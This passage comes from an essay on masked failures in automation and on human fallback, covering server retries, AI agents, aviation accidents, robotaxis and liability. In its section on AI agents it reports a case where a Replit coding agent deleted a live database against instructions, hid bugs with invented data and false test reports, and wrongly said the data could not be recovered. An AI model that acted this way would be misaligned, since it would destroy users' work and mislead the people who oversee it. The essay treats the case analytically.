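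Retries can also hide the approach of the overload. In an invented example, a service can process 100 requests a second and receives 70 new ones. If an attempt fails, the customer's software retries up to three times. Suppose that a fault makes a share p of attempts fail at random, and that a failed attempt takes as much of the service's time as a successful one. The number of attempts per second is

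load = 70 × (1 + p + p² + p³)

The customer sees a failure only if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability p⁴.

| Attempts that fail | Requests that customers see fail | Load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 78 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 87 |
| 30% | 0.81% | 99 |

When 30% of attempts fail, the service is nearly saturated, but more than 99% of requests still succeed. This is masking in the full sense, and the load corresponds to the tank's valve. At 31%, the load exceeds the capacity of 100 and a queue forms. Attempts then time out while waiting, and the resulting retries lengthen the queue. If every attempt times out, each request is sent four times and the load reaches 280.

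Repairing the original fault no longer restores the service, because 280 attempts a second are arriving and it can process only 100. To recover, the operators have to stop the retries, empty the queue or cut new requests below 25 a second, although the service normally handles 70 easily. An operator can therefore find and fix the cause of decompensation in a system with retries and still have no working service, whereas plugging the hole in the leaking tank ends the emergency.

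Many services also add capacity automatically, starting extra servers when demand rises. This keeps response times normal until no more servers are available, but until then only the number of servers shows the strain. Once retries dominate the traffic, the extra servers would have to handle 280 requests a second instead of 70. New capacity can make the failure worse, as it did at AWS when servers without network settings failed health checks.

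*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) supports the emphasis on retries, citing an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in which retries helped sustain more than half. The paper also lists the whole AWS outage as a metastable failure, which seems too broad. The queue of expiring registrations fits the definition well, but the empty directory entry does not, because no feedback was sustaining it. It stayed broken until someone repaired it.

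*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to interactions in which each part of a system stabilises itself after a shock and thereby destabilises another. The paper simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30, with clients resending unanswered requests every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows indefinitely, even though demand has returned to 30. The standard remedy is to reject some requests, but the paper argues that it is often better to change the order of work. If the server processes new requests before retries, it can recover without rejecting any.

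#### An experiment with an AI server

AI agents call a language model at almost every step, so an overloaded model server affects them directly. Zhang and Wang (2026) deliberately overloaded such a server in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. Requests arrived at 60% of its capacity, rose to 270% for 107 seconds and then returned to 60% for twelve minutes. The simulated customers gave up on an attempt after two minutes. In some runs they retried up to three times, one more than the default in OpenAI's software for developers.

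Without retries, the server recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge, but with them it delivered none of the requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge. Zhang and Wang then had the server drop a request as soon as the customer gave up. That raised the share delivered to between 12% and 38%, but never restored normal service. The wait in the queue was about as long as customers were willing to wait, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before it expired. In the runs they traced, 79% to 85% of the server's work reading requests went into requests it later abandoned.

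The server's counter missed a third to a half of that work because it records a request only when the first word of the answer appears. An engineer relying on this counter would have thought the server had spare capacity, which is why a useful measure of load has to include wasted work.

Two remedies worked. Limiting retries to 10% of new requests restored service but left many requests from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same request got every request answered, though some were late. The traffic was artificial and ran on a single processor, so the percentages will differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple enough that it should be the same.

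### When an AI agent does the correcting

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and changing it until it works. Like a controller, it compares each result with a target and acts on the difference. The person who set the task usually looks only at the final result, not at the attempts before it.

Suppose an agent produces a sales report every night from a supplier's data. One night the supplier renames a column, the program fails, and the agent patches it before morning. Over the next few months the agent adds a dozen more patches, including one that fills in missing prices from the previous month, and the report still arrives on time every day. When the agent can no longer produce the report, the person who takes over has to understand everything the supplier changed as well as the patches, which nobody has read. The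 agent's corrections stay in the program, unlike a heater's extra output, which disappears when someone switches the heater off. This makes the transfer bumpy in a way that control engineers do not have to consider.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, publicly reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it, although he had told it to make no changes. Earlier in the project, he had found that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports. After the deletion, the agent told him that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

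The invented data were a false reading rather than masking, because Lemkin's application was still broken while its output looked right. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 actually kept the wings level. In both cases, the person in charge learned of the problems late. The false report about the database was arguably worse because it concerned the recovery itself, whereas a pilot who takes over doesn't depend on the autopilot to find out whether the rudder still works. This is one user's account of one product, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen.

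#### An envelope without edges

An autopilot's designers can define its envelope with numerical limits, such as a maximum bank angle or a minimum speed. These limits are useful because the autopilot's behavior changes smoothly within them. If it can hold an aircraft level at 200 knots and at 210, pilots can rely on it at 205.

Language models do not work like that. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, added three close variants of each, and put all 544 questions to 18 models six times each.

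The six answers give two quite different scores. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, and someone picks four of those answers at random, the chance that all four are correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct answers out of six, any four picked will include a correct one, so the model's best performance is 100%. The chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or one in three. For a whole family of four questions, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four chances together. The result is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct.

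| Model | Correct on a single try | At least 1 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

By their best performance, all five models can do nearly everything in the test. By their consistent performance, they differ enormously.

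When drawing an envelope, where the failures fall matters more than how many there are. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail its close variants. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined. An agent's performance on one task is therefore a weaker guide to its performance on a nearly identical task than one would hope.

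Operators also can't reliably predict where an agent will fail from how hard they find a task themselves. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which the models often got wrong. Across question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. A supervisor who checks only the parts of an agent's work that look hard may miss errors in the parts that look easy.

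These figures exaggerate the everyday problem. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had failed, so the test favors questions that models find difficult. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants, so their consistency is unknown. The test also consists of single questions without tools, whereas an agent can often check its work and try again.

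#### What trying again conceals

Retrying raises an agent's performance from what it achieves consistently towards the best it can achieve. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent can tell whether each step has worked, and it may try each step up to four times.

| Chance that one try works | Task completed without retries | Task completed with retries | Average tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 99.8% | 1.1 |
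| 70% | 0.1% | 85% | 1.4 |
| 50% | about one in a million | 28% | 1.9 |

An agent that retries failed steps can complete almost all its tasks when each try works 90% of the time. If the work gets harder and that rate falls to 70%, most tasks still succeed, but at 50% most fail. The number of tries per step rises well before failures become common, so it would serve as a warning, as the turned control wheel could have.

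The example assumes that failures are independent and that the agent detects them all, and both assumptions favour the agent. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, where trying again would not help. An agent that cannot recognise a wrong answer will not try again, and passes the error to the next step. In the studies of agents that Kelly and colleagues review, agents often fail to finish long tasks, their success falls sharply as tasks get longer, and their consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

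#### Picking up the work

A person who takes over from an agent usually has much more time than a pilot who takes over from an autopilot. The agent can stop partway through writing a program while the person spends a day reading the code, and programmers routinely keep old versions they can return to. Time is short only when the agent is running a live service, where its changes affect customers immediately and a mistake may destroy something before anyone looks, as with Lemkin's database.

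Someone who takes over an agent's program may have time to read it and still not understand it. They can write code but are unsure which parts are finished, which are temporary patches and which problem each patch was meant to solve. Similarly, the airline pilots who had to navigate without their computer could still tune a radio beacon, but mostly lost track of where they were in the procedure. People who have relied on agents for a long time may also have lost some skill, as the Polish doctors may have.

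EPRI notes that grid operators commonly leave time between switching actions so that they can see the effect of one before taking the next. A similar rule of thumb would help with AI agents, which can make a hundred changes in the time it takes a person to review one. If an agent stops at intervals and lists what it has changed, what it has tried and what it has worked around, the person never has more than one interval's changes to catch up on. However, the agent works more slowly, and somebody has to read the list.

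## Whether a person should be the fallback

Asking someone to review an AI agent's changes, or to sit behind an autopilot for hours, makes sense only if that person can do something useful when the automation fails. The usual argument for a human fallback has four premises:

- Automation will sometimes meet conditions outside its operating envelope.
- People can handle some of those conditions.
- No automatic response would handle them better.
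- It is fair to hold the person responsible for the outcome.

A human fallback makes a system safer only if the first three conditions are all true. Responsibility is a separate question, because the best available rescuer may still not deserve the blame when a rescue fails.

### Conditions nobody planned for

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it, according to *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA. The crew and an instructor who was on board as a passenger found that they could steer a little by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of thrust. They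 reached the runway at Sioux City, but the aircraft crashed on landing, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Other DC-10 pilots later tried the same technique in a simulator and could not control the pitch precisely.

Sarter and colleagues call this an "n+1" problem. However many failures the designers plan for, there is probably one more.

Software can also fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The flight computers of an Airbus A330 received the angle of attack from three separate units. They normally averaged two of the three values, and if either one jumped, they used a stored value for the next 1.2 seconds. The designers had not allowed for several jumps 1.2 seconds apart. On 7 October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72 produced such jumps, and the computers twice pushed the nose down sharply. The captain worked out that his display was unreliable, flew by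 hand using the first officer's, and landed.

Sarter and colleagues also argue that AI cannot replace pilots because it lacks common sense, stops learning after its training, finds correlations without understanding causes and cannot reason about ethics. They take these points from a 2021 article, and one of their examples is an image classifier that mistook an apple for an iPod because of a label stuck to it. AI has improved so much since then that this list is a weak reason for keeping pilots. The n+1 argument holds up better because it depends on what designers can foresee and test. Kelly and colleagues found capable models that answered three versions of a simple question perfectly and failed the fourth, a gap nobody could have predicted.

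### What the FAA's studies found

A few famous landings can't show how often people succeed. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, reviewed broader evidence for the FAA. Its members coded 734 incident reports from 2001 to 2007, along with official reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. They interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. They also had summaries from 9,155 ordinary flights on which a trained observer sat in the cockpit.

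The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of those flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer. Pilots therefore deal with the unexpected routinely. These figures are better evidence for keeping a person to change the plan than to take over the controls, because the autopilot can usually fly a new route once someone has entered it.

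Malfunctions appeared in more than half of the major incidents but in only 15% of the accidents (about four of the 26). PARC/CAST accurately describe the incidents as cases in which pilots successfully dealt with the malfunction, but an event that ended worse would have been counted as an accident.

More than 60% of the accident reports identified an error in manual flying. More than half found that the pilots were out of the loop and unprepared to take control, and about a quarter found that they had too much confidence in the automation. Crews also did badly at abandoning a landing approach, a manoeuvre they seldom perform. Only 3% of crews abandoned an unstable approach, and 98% of those then exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

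To study success, Sarter and colleagues reviewed 92 publications and analysed 14 accidents from 1988 to 2018 that ended better than expected. Much of what they found was people judging when to disregard a procedure. After an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the crew received nearly 60 messages from the aircraft's monitoring system. Some were instructions to balance the fuel by pumping it from the sound wing into the damaged one. The crew ignored them because they could see that the damaged wing was leaking.

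Even so, there were five pilots on the flight deck, and they took 50 minutes to work through the relevant checklists. In half of the 14 accidents, the pilots on duty had help from others who happened to be on board. This is good evidence that people can handle such failures, but weaker evidence that two people can do so without help.

The study also compares five flights that lost power from both engines:

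| Flight | Height when the engines lost power | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 feet | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 0 of 306 |
| SAS 751 | about 3,000 feet | 0 of 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 | about 1,500 feet | 43 of 58 |

Sarter and colleagues point to calm and good communication in the three crews who lost nobody. But they judged the crews knowing how each flight had ended, and the flights differed in other ways. The Tuninter crew ran out of fuel because a mechanic had fitted gauges meant for a smaller aircraft, and these showed plenty left. The TransAsia 235 crew, who were the human fallback, caused the emergency themselves by mistakenly shutting down the working engine when only the other had a fault.

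Most of the 14 accidents began with something nobody could miss, such as an explosion, a fire or an engine stopping. Failures that develop gradually are harder to notice. Sarter and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which the airspeed readings became unreliable and a warning light came on. The light was noticed before a louder warning sounded by 67% of ordinary two-pilot crews and 33% of pilots flying alone, and a masked fault may not trigger a light at all.

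The two studies are less independent than they look, since the FAA sponsored both and Nadine Sarter also belonged to the 2013 group. Together they show that people can handle some of the conditions that designers did not foresee, but neither shows what share.

### Rescues that leave no record

Accident reports alone can wrongly suggest that aircraft would be safer without crews, because investigators don't write reports on flights that land normally. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft suffer a serious failure. The crews land 950 of them safely and 50 crash, and crew error contributes to 40 of the crashes. Someone who reads the 50 accident reports will learn, correctly, that crew error contributed to 80% of the accidents, but won't learn about the 950 safe landings.

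PARC/CAST found very few sources of data on pilots overcoming a problem. The pilots' union, ALPA, likewise complains in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that the threats pilots manage successfully regularly go unnoticed.

The 2023 study by Sarter and colleagues corrects for this by focusing on what crews do well and leaving out all their errors. For example, it omits that the crew of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its roof in 1988, descended faster than the emergency checklist advised for a damaged airframe. This is a sensible way to study skill, but neither a collection of successes nor a collection of crashes can show how often crews succeed.

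Even a full record of rescues would not settle whether to keep the crew, because people also crash aircraft that have nothing wrong with them. Let f be the number of serious failures per million flights, r the share that a crew would rescue, b the share that the best automatic response would rescue, and h the number of accidents per million flights that crews cause by themselves. If the choice is between one fallback and the other, the crew is safer when

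f · (r − b) > h

Suppose f = 10, r = 0.9 and h = 2. With no automatic response, the crew prevents nine of the ten accidents and causes two others. If an automatic response could rescue 80% of the failures (b = 0.8), the crew would prevent only one more accident than the automatic response would, and would still cause two. Accident files give some idea of h, but nobody has good figures for r or b.

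Cockpit observers avoid the bias because they record whatever happens on the flights they join, but serious failures are too rare for them to see many. At the earlier example's rate of one serious autopilot fault per 10,000 hours, 9,155 two-hour flights would have about two such faults.

### The crew who recovered: Spirit 970

Twelve years before the loss of Air Algérie 5017, another crew survived the same kind of icing. On 4 June 2002, Spirit Airlines Flight 970, an MD-82 with 111 people on board, was flying from Denver to Florida. It was cruising over Kansas at 33,000 feet with its autopilot and autothrottle on and its engine anti-icing off when ice crystals partly blocked the engines' inlet probes. As on the Air Algérie flight, the false readings made the autothrottle supply too little thrust, and the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude.

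According to the flight recorder data in the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report*, the speed fell from 272 to 209 knots in just over five minutes, and the nose rose from about 1 degree to 5. Both engines then lost nearly all their power, and 24 seconds later the speed was down to 187 knots. About nine minutes before the engines failed, the pressure readings had jumped and the speed had dropped by 9 knots in 16 seconds, then recovered within a minute and a half. The pilots said in interviews that they noticed nothing wrong until just before the stall.

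The pilots had many signs of trouble. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, lists the falling speed, the rising nose and throttles that kept moving back. The pressure ratio gauge was rising while the compressor speeds, exhaust temperature and fuel flow were all falling, a combination inconsistent with a healthy engine.

When the stall warning came, the captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The crew turned on the anti-icing and descended. They shut down the right engine because it was overheating and restarted it at about 17,000 feet. The left engine recovered by itself, and they landed at Wichita with nobody hurt.

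| | Spirit 970 | Air Algérie 5017 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Day, in and out of cloud | Night, near storms |
| Loss of speed before the stall | About 5 minutes | About 5½ minutes |
| Autopilot | Crew disconnected it when the warning came | Stayed on for 25 seconds after the stick shaker started |
| Crew's inputs | Nose down | Mainly nose up |
| Outcome | All 111 people unhurt | All 116 people died |

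The two crews monitored about equally badly, but they handled the aircraft differently in the few seconds after the warning. SKYbrary lists a third case from the same family of aircraft, a West Caribbean Airways MD-82 whose crew tried to cruise too high in 2005, stalled and did not recover. Three cases with different causes and one recovery are not enough to calculate a rate, but they suggest that a crew who have missed a slow decline may or may not do the right thing at the end of it.

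The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Spirit incident as the crew's failure to check the engine instruments and recognise the loss of speed. That finding is fair, but it means that a successful rescue was recorded as a crew error.

A computer could have compared the pressure ratio with the fuel flow and compressor speeds, and detected the false reading more reliably and much earlier than either crew. After the Air Algérie crash, investigators asked for a quick way to detect a false pressure ratio, according to SKYbrary. They also asked the manufacturer to study heating the probes permanently, which would prevent the failure without relying on pilots to remember to switch the heating on.

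### Automatic responses that act within seconds

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when the path is about to touch the ground, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived. The system rolled the wings level and started to pull up while he was still regaining consciousness.

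A person reacts too slowly to do this job. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres a second loses about 450 metres of height while it pulls out at five times the force of gravity. It falls at 177 metres a second until the pull begins, so a pilot who needs three seconds to understand the situation and respond loses another 530 metres, more than the manoeuvre itself. The computer can wait until the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

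Avoiding the ground suits automation unusually well because the terrain is mapped and the same manoeuvre is right almost every time. The system works only if the aircraft can still perform that manoeuvre.

Engineers have generalised the idea as run-time assurance. A complicated main controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify, runs the system most of the time. A simple monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe, and switches to the backup just before it no longer could. For a car that approaches a stationary lorry at a steady speed v, with brakes that slow it by a and a check every Δt seconds, the main controller may continue as long as

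d − v · Δt ≥ v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the lorry. At 130 km/h, with good brakes (a = 8 m/s²) and ten checks a second, the backup takes over about 85 metres away and stops the car just in time. The main controller can be as unpredictable as it likes beyond that distance.

The guarantee depends on an accurate value of a. With the overheated brakes from the earlier example, the monitor would still use 8 for a and switch at 85 metres, but the car would need 163 metres to stop, so it would hit the lorry at about 90 km/h. Masking hides the loss of braking from a backup controller as well as from a driver. A monitor that also tracked how hard the automation had been braking could correct its estimate, which few drivers could do.

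A backup also cannot add power to a saturated actuator. In the leaking tank, the valve is already wide open after minute 60, so no controller that takes over then can open it further.

The other weakness of automatic protection is that it can act on false readings. The computers on Qantas 72 responded to an excessive angle of attack that did not exist, and MCAS pushed the nose down because of one bad sensor. Such protection has also helped. In January 2009, birds stopped both engines of US Airways Flight 1549. The captain chose to land on the Hudson River, and the computer helped keep the wing from stalling. The NTSB found that the automatic limit on the angle of attack played a positive part, as PARC/CAST note. The formula for choosing one fallback or the other leaves out this division of labour between captain and computer.

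### When stopping is safe

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. Under the UN's lane-keeping rules, it does so by itself if the driver ignores a demand to take over. This is clearly better than carrying on with nobody in charge, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle that the vehicles behind may hit.

Stopping safely also depends on the automation assessing its situation correctly. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, but it was wrong here because the system had wrongly identified what the car had hit and where she was.

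A larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its reading of the junction. Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers stopped in the street, some of them at junctions, and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service that evening.

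An automated taxi that pauses at a junction for a minute is a nuisance, but the pause may prevent a crash. If dozens pause at once, they can block a road that fire engines need. So a stopped car is in a safe state only if there is room to go around it, which depends partly on how many others have stopped.

An invented fleet shows how quickly the staff fall behind. It has 800 cars and ten remote staff, who each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour between them. On an ordinary day each car asks for help about once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. During a power cut, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour. Because a waiting car does not ask again, the queue stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

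3 × (800 − w) = 600

This gives w = 600. Three-quarters of the fleet is standing still at any moment, and each request takes an hour to answer.

| | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten staff | 600 | 1 hour |
| Twenty staff | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Ten staff, cars ask a tenth as often | almost none | about a minute |

Doubling the staff who answer the cars' requests for help still leaves half the fleet stopped in the road. Having the cars request help less frequently often works far better. Waymo announced changes of this kind, including giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. However, some of the requests that such changes eliminate may have been useful.

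The trouble arose because the cars shared a small group of people as their fallback. Ten people can look after 800 cars if the cars get into difficulty at different times, but a power cut puts them all in difficulty at once. If a storm ices up fifty airliners, none has to wait for help, because each has its own crew. Some proposals for airliners with fewer pilots would lose this advantage by having ground staff support several aircraft at once. Sarter and colleagues asked how those staff would cope if several aircraft had severe problems at the same time, and found that most experiments had tested only simple events, such as a diversion for bad weather. They add that a pilot has to notice a problem before calling the ground for help, and a problem that develops slowly may not trigger an alert.

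Aircraft are also gaining something like a safe state. Garmin sells a system for small aircraft that chooses an airport and lands there if the pilot is incapacitated. It works only if the aircraft still flies normally, so it doesn't help with damage such as a missing wing panel.

### The case for more automation and the case for people

The best argument for more automation is that engineers can fix a program once for every aircraft, whereas each crew has to learn separately. In 2004 the NTSB wrote to the FAA about the Spirit crew's escape, and the FAA sent out a bulletin and later a notice, *High Altitude Icing Conditions*. But in 2014 another crew flew the same family of aircraft into ice crystals with the anti-icing off. A change to the autothrottle's software would not have depended on anyone remembering a notice.

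Automation can also take over the rescues that people cite in favour of pilots. After United 232, NASA engineers wrote software that steers an aircraft by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, on a runway. Experienced pilots had failed at this task in the simulator. Computers don't get tired, and they don't panic and shut down the wrong engine. As automation improves, the people behind it get less practice and become a worse fallback, so a half-automated system may not be a stable compromise. Norman's complaint about automation of intermediate intelligence also favours fuller automation, if designers can get past that stage.

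Supporters of human control can reply that NASA wrote its software after the crash, so a person had to handle the failure the first time. They can also argue that copies of a program share its defects. The flaw in MCAS was in every 737 MAX, but the three crews who encountered it responded differently, and one of them landed. Safety managers usually try to reduce variation among people, but it is useful when the standard response is wrong.

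Pilots also prevent accidents by avoiding storms, carrying extra fuel when they expect delays and questioning instructions that look odd. Removing them from the cockpit would mean losing this work as well as the rescues, and then having to find out which parts of it mattered. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* claims that technology as safe as a second pilot is decades away, but that forecast comes from the pilots' union and is hard to credit given the recent pace of AI. The argument about prevention doesn't depend on the forecast, because even a very good system would first need a record of safe operation over millions of ordinary flights.

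These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of failure. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, or has happened before and has a known remedy, the automatic response is usually better. A person is worth having as the fallback when the failure is new, obvious and slow enough to think about. Neither handles masked failures well. The driver with overheated brakes and the backup controller with the wrong value of *a* crash for the same reason, and better information would help both more than replacing one with the other.

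### Who answers for a failed rescue

Blaming a person for failing to take over seems fair only if they could have known that something was wrong and had enough time, working controls and suitable training. Masking hides the problem from them and leaves less time to respond. On Comair 3272, the pilots had about two seconds before the aircraft was nearly upside down. The captain of China Airlines 006 is easier to criticise because the bank was displayed for most of a minute, although the autopilot had hidden its cause until then.

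The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the test driver, who had been looking at a phone instead of the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but Bainbridge had described that job, watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, as close to impossible in 1983.

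On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of Air France 447 and held them solely culpable for the 228 deaths (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors accused Airbus of underestimating the danger of blocked speed probes and not warning airlines urgently enough, and Air France of not preparing its pilots for the failure. The court imposed the maximum fine of €225,000.

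A lower court had acquitted both companies in April 2023. It accepted that they had made careless errors, but found "no indisputable link of causality" between those errors and the crash. Causation is hard to prove here because, to convict, a court has to be satisfied that better warnings or training would have changed what three pilots did in four and a half minutes. Airspeed readings also failed for 13 other crews, who had much the same preparation and mostly held their altitude. This weakens the prosecution's case, but the companies could equally have been lucky that those 13 failures didn't end in a crash.

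The verdict is compatible with the accident investigators' finding that the crew caused the stall, because a person can cause a crash without being to blame if they had no fair chance of doing better. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de Cassation, which rules on points of law. Airbus objected that the decision contradicted both the public prosecutor's submissions and the earlier acquittal.

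On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair, the Spanish company that owned and operated the Air Algérie aircraft, of involuntary manslaughter. The court imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, as prosecutors had requested at the trial in March, according to allAfrica's *Crash d'Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) describes the families' relief, 4,449 days after the crash.

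This conviction is hard to reconcile with the official investigation. The contributing factors that SKYbrary lists are a procedure in the manufacturer's manual that did not suit this kind of icing, a lack of information for airlines about blocked probes, the late stall warning, and the autopilot's tendency to raise the nose after the stall. An airline is responsible for training its crews, and this crew handled the stall badly. But the airline did not write the autopilot's logic, and the company that did was not a defendant.

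Both verdicts weaken one reason for keeping a person at the controls, that somebody has to be answerable. A court can hold a company answerable whether or not a pilot was there. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable by law for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for the way it drives. The immunity ends a set time after the car signals that person to take over, so a driver who is slow to understand what has gone wrong can still be blamed.

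## What it costs to keep a person ready

A company that relies on people to take over when automation fails has to pay for practice, tests and spare staff every year, but it benefits only on the rare days when a failure happens. It can therefore cut back on readiness for years without seeing any harm.

### Fewer takeovers, larger losses

A simple model shows what readiness is worth. Over a year,

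expected loss = N · p · c

where N is the number of times somebody needs to take over, p is the share of those takeovers that fail, and c is the average loss from a failure. In an invented chemical plant, the operators need to take over 100 times a year and fail 1% of the time. The owners then install better automation, which leaves only 10 takeovers a year. The operators now get less practice, and the faults that still reach them are the difficult ones, so they fail 15% of the time. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the results are:

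| | Old automation | Better automation |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers needed each year | 100 | 10 |
| Share that fail | 1% | 15% |
| Expected loss each year | 1 | 1.5 |

With the better automation, operators take over one-tenth as often, but the plant's losses are 50% higher. The two systems have equal losses when 10 · p = 1, meaning 10% of takeovers fail. Below that rate, the better automation reduces losses even though each takeover is riskier than before.

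If the automation improved until it needed only one takeover a year, the break-even share would be 100%, meaning the plant would lose no more than it did originally even if the operators failed every time. Very reliable automation can therefore make a system safer while its human fallback becomes almost useless. This assumes that each failure causes the same loss as before. Masking may increase that loss, because the fault has had longer to grow. If each failure with the better automation caused twice the loss, the break-even share at 10 takeovers a year would fall to 5%.

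Real values of N and p are hard to get. A log of autopilot disconnections doesn't give N, since it leaves out the occasions when somebody should have taken over and nobody noticed. Estimating p requires counting successful takeovers as well as failed ones. The plant would need to observe about 200 takeovers to tell a true failure share of 15% from the break-even 10% with reasonable confidence. At 10 a year, that would take two decades, during which both the staff and the software would change.

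Owners who want to know sooner whether staff are ready have to test them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a test for people who check work alongside an automated checker. The organisation switches the checker off and gives staff new cases of the kind they would face if it failed, some with planted errors. It counts false alarms as well as misses, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can distinguish staff who catch half the errors from staff who catch 90%, but it is too small to show skill fading from one period to the next. Staff who know about the test will probably do better than they would in a real failure.

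### Does the best automation need the most training?

Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automation might require the most operator training, because its operators rarely have to intervene and so don't learn about the process by dealing with frequent alarms in their normal work.

Testing this in the model takes two more assumptions. The first is that the plant's operators need 20 takeovers a year, real or simulated, to keep the share of takeovers they fail at 1%, and that this share rises to 15% without that practice. The second is that each simulated takeover costs 0.02, which is a fiftieth of the loss from one failure.

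| Real takeovers a year | Simulated takeovers needed | Cost of practice | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

As Bainbridge suspected, operators need more training as the automation improves. But the training brings less benefit, because there are fewer takeovers in which to use the skill. With one real takeover a year, the plant would spend 0.38 to prevent a loss of 0.14. The spending would make sense only if a failure cost nearly three times as much. Her remark is therefore good advice for an airline or a nuclear plant, where one failure can be a catastrophe, but not for a bottling line.

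*The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a stronger version of the irony, which it credits to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). In this version, people learn only from cases in which the AI fails, and forget when they leave the work to it. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on a share of cases equal to

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. As π approaches zero, h approaches 1, so people working with a nearly perfect AI would have to do nearly everything themselves. For radiologists, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine cases in ten.

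That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. *The Institutional Window* also considers what happens if they learn something, and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves. The rise can be tiny, however. If people learn and forget at the same rate, the formula gives:

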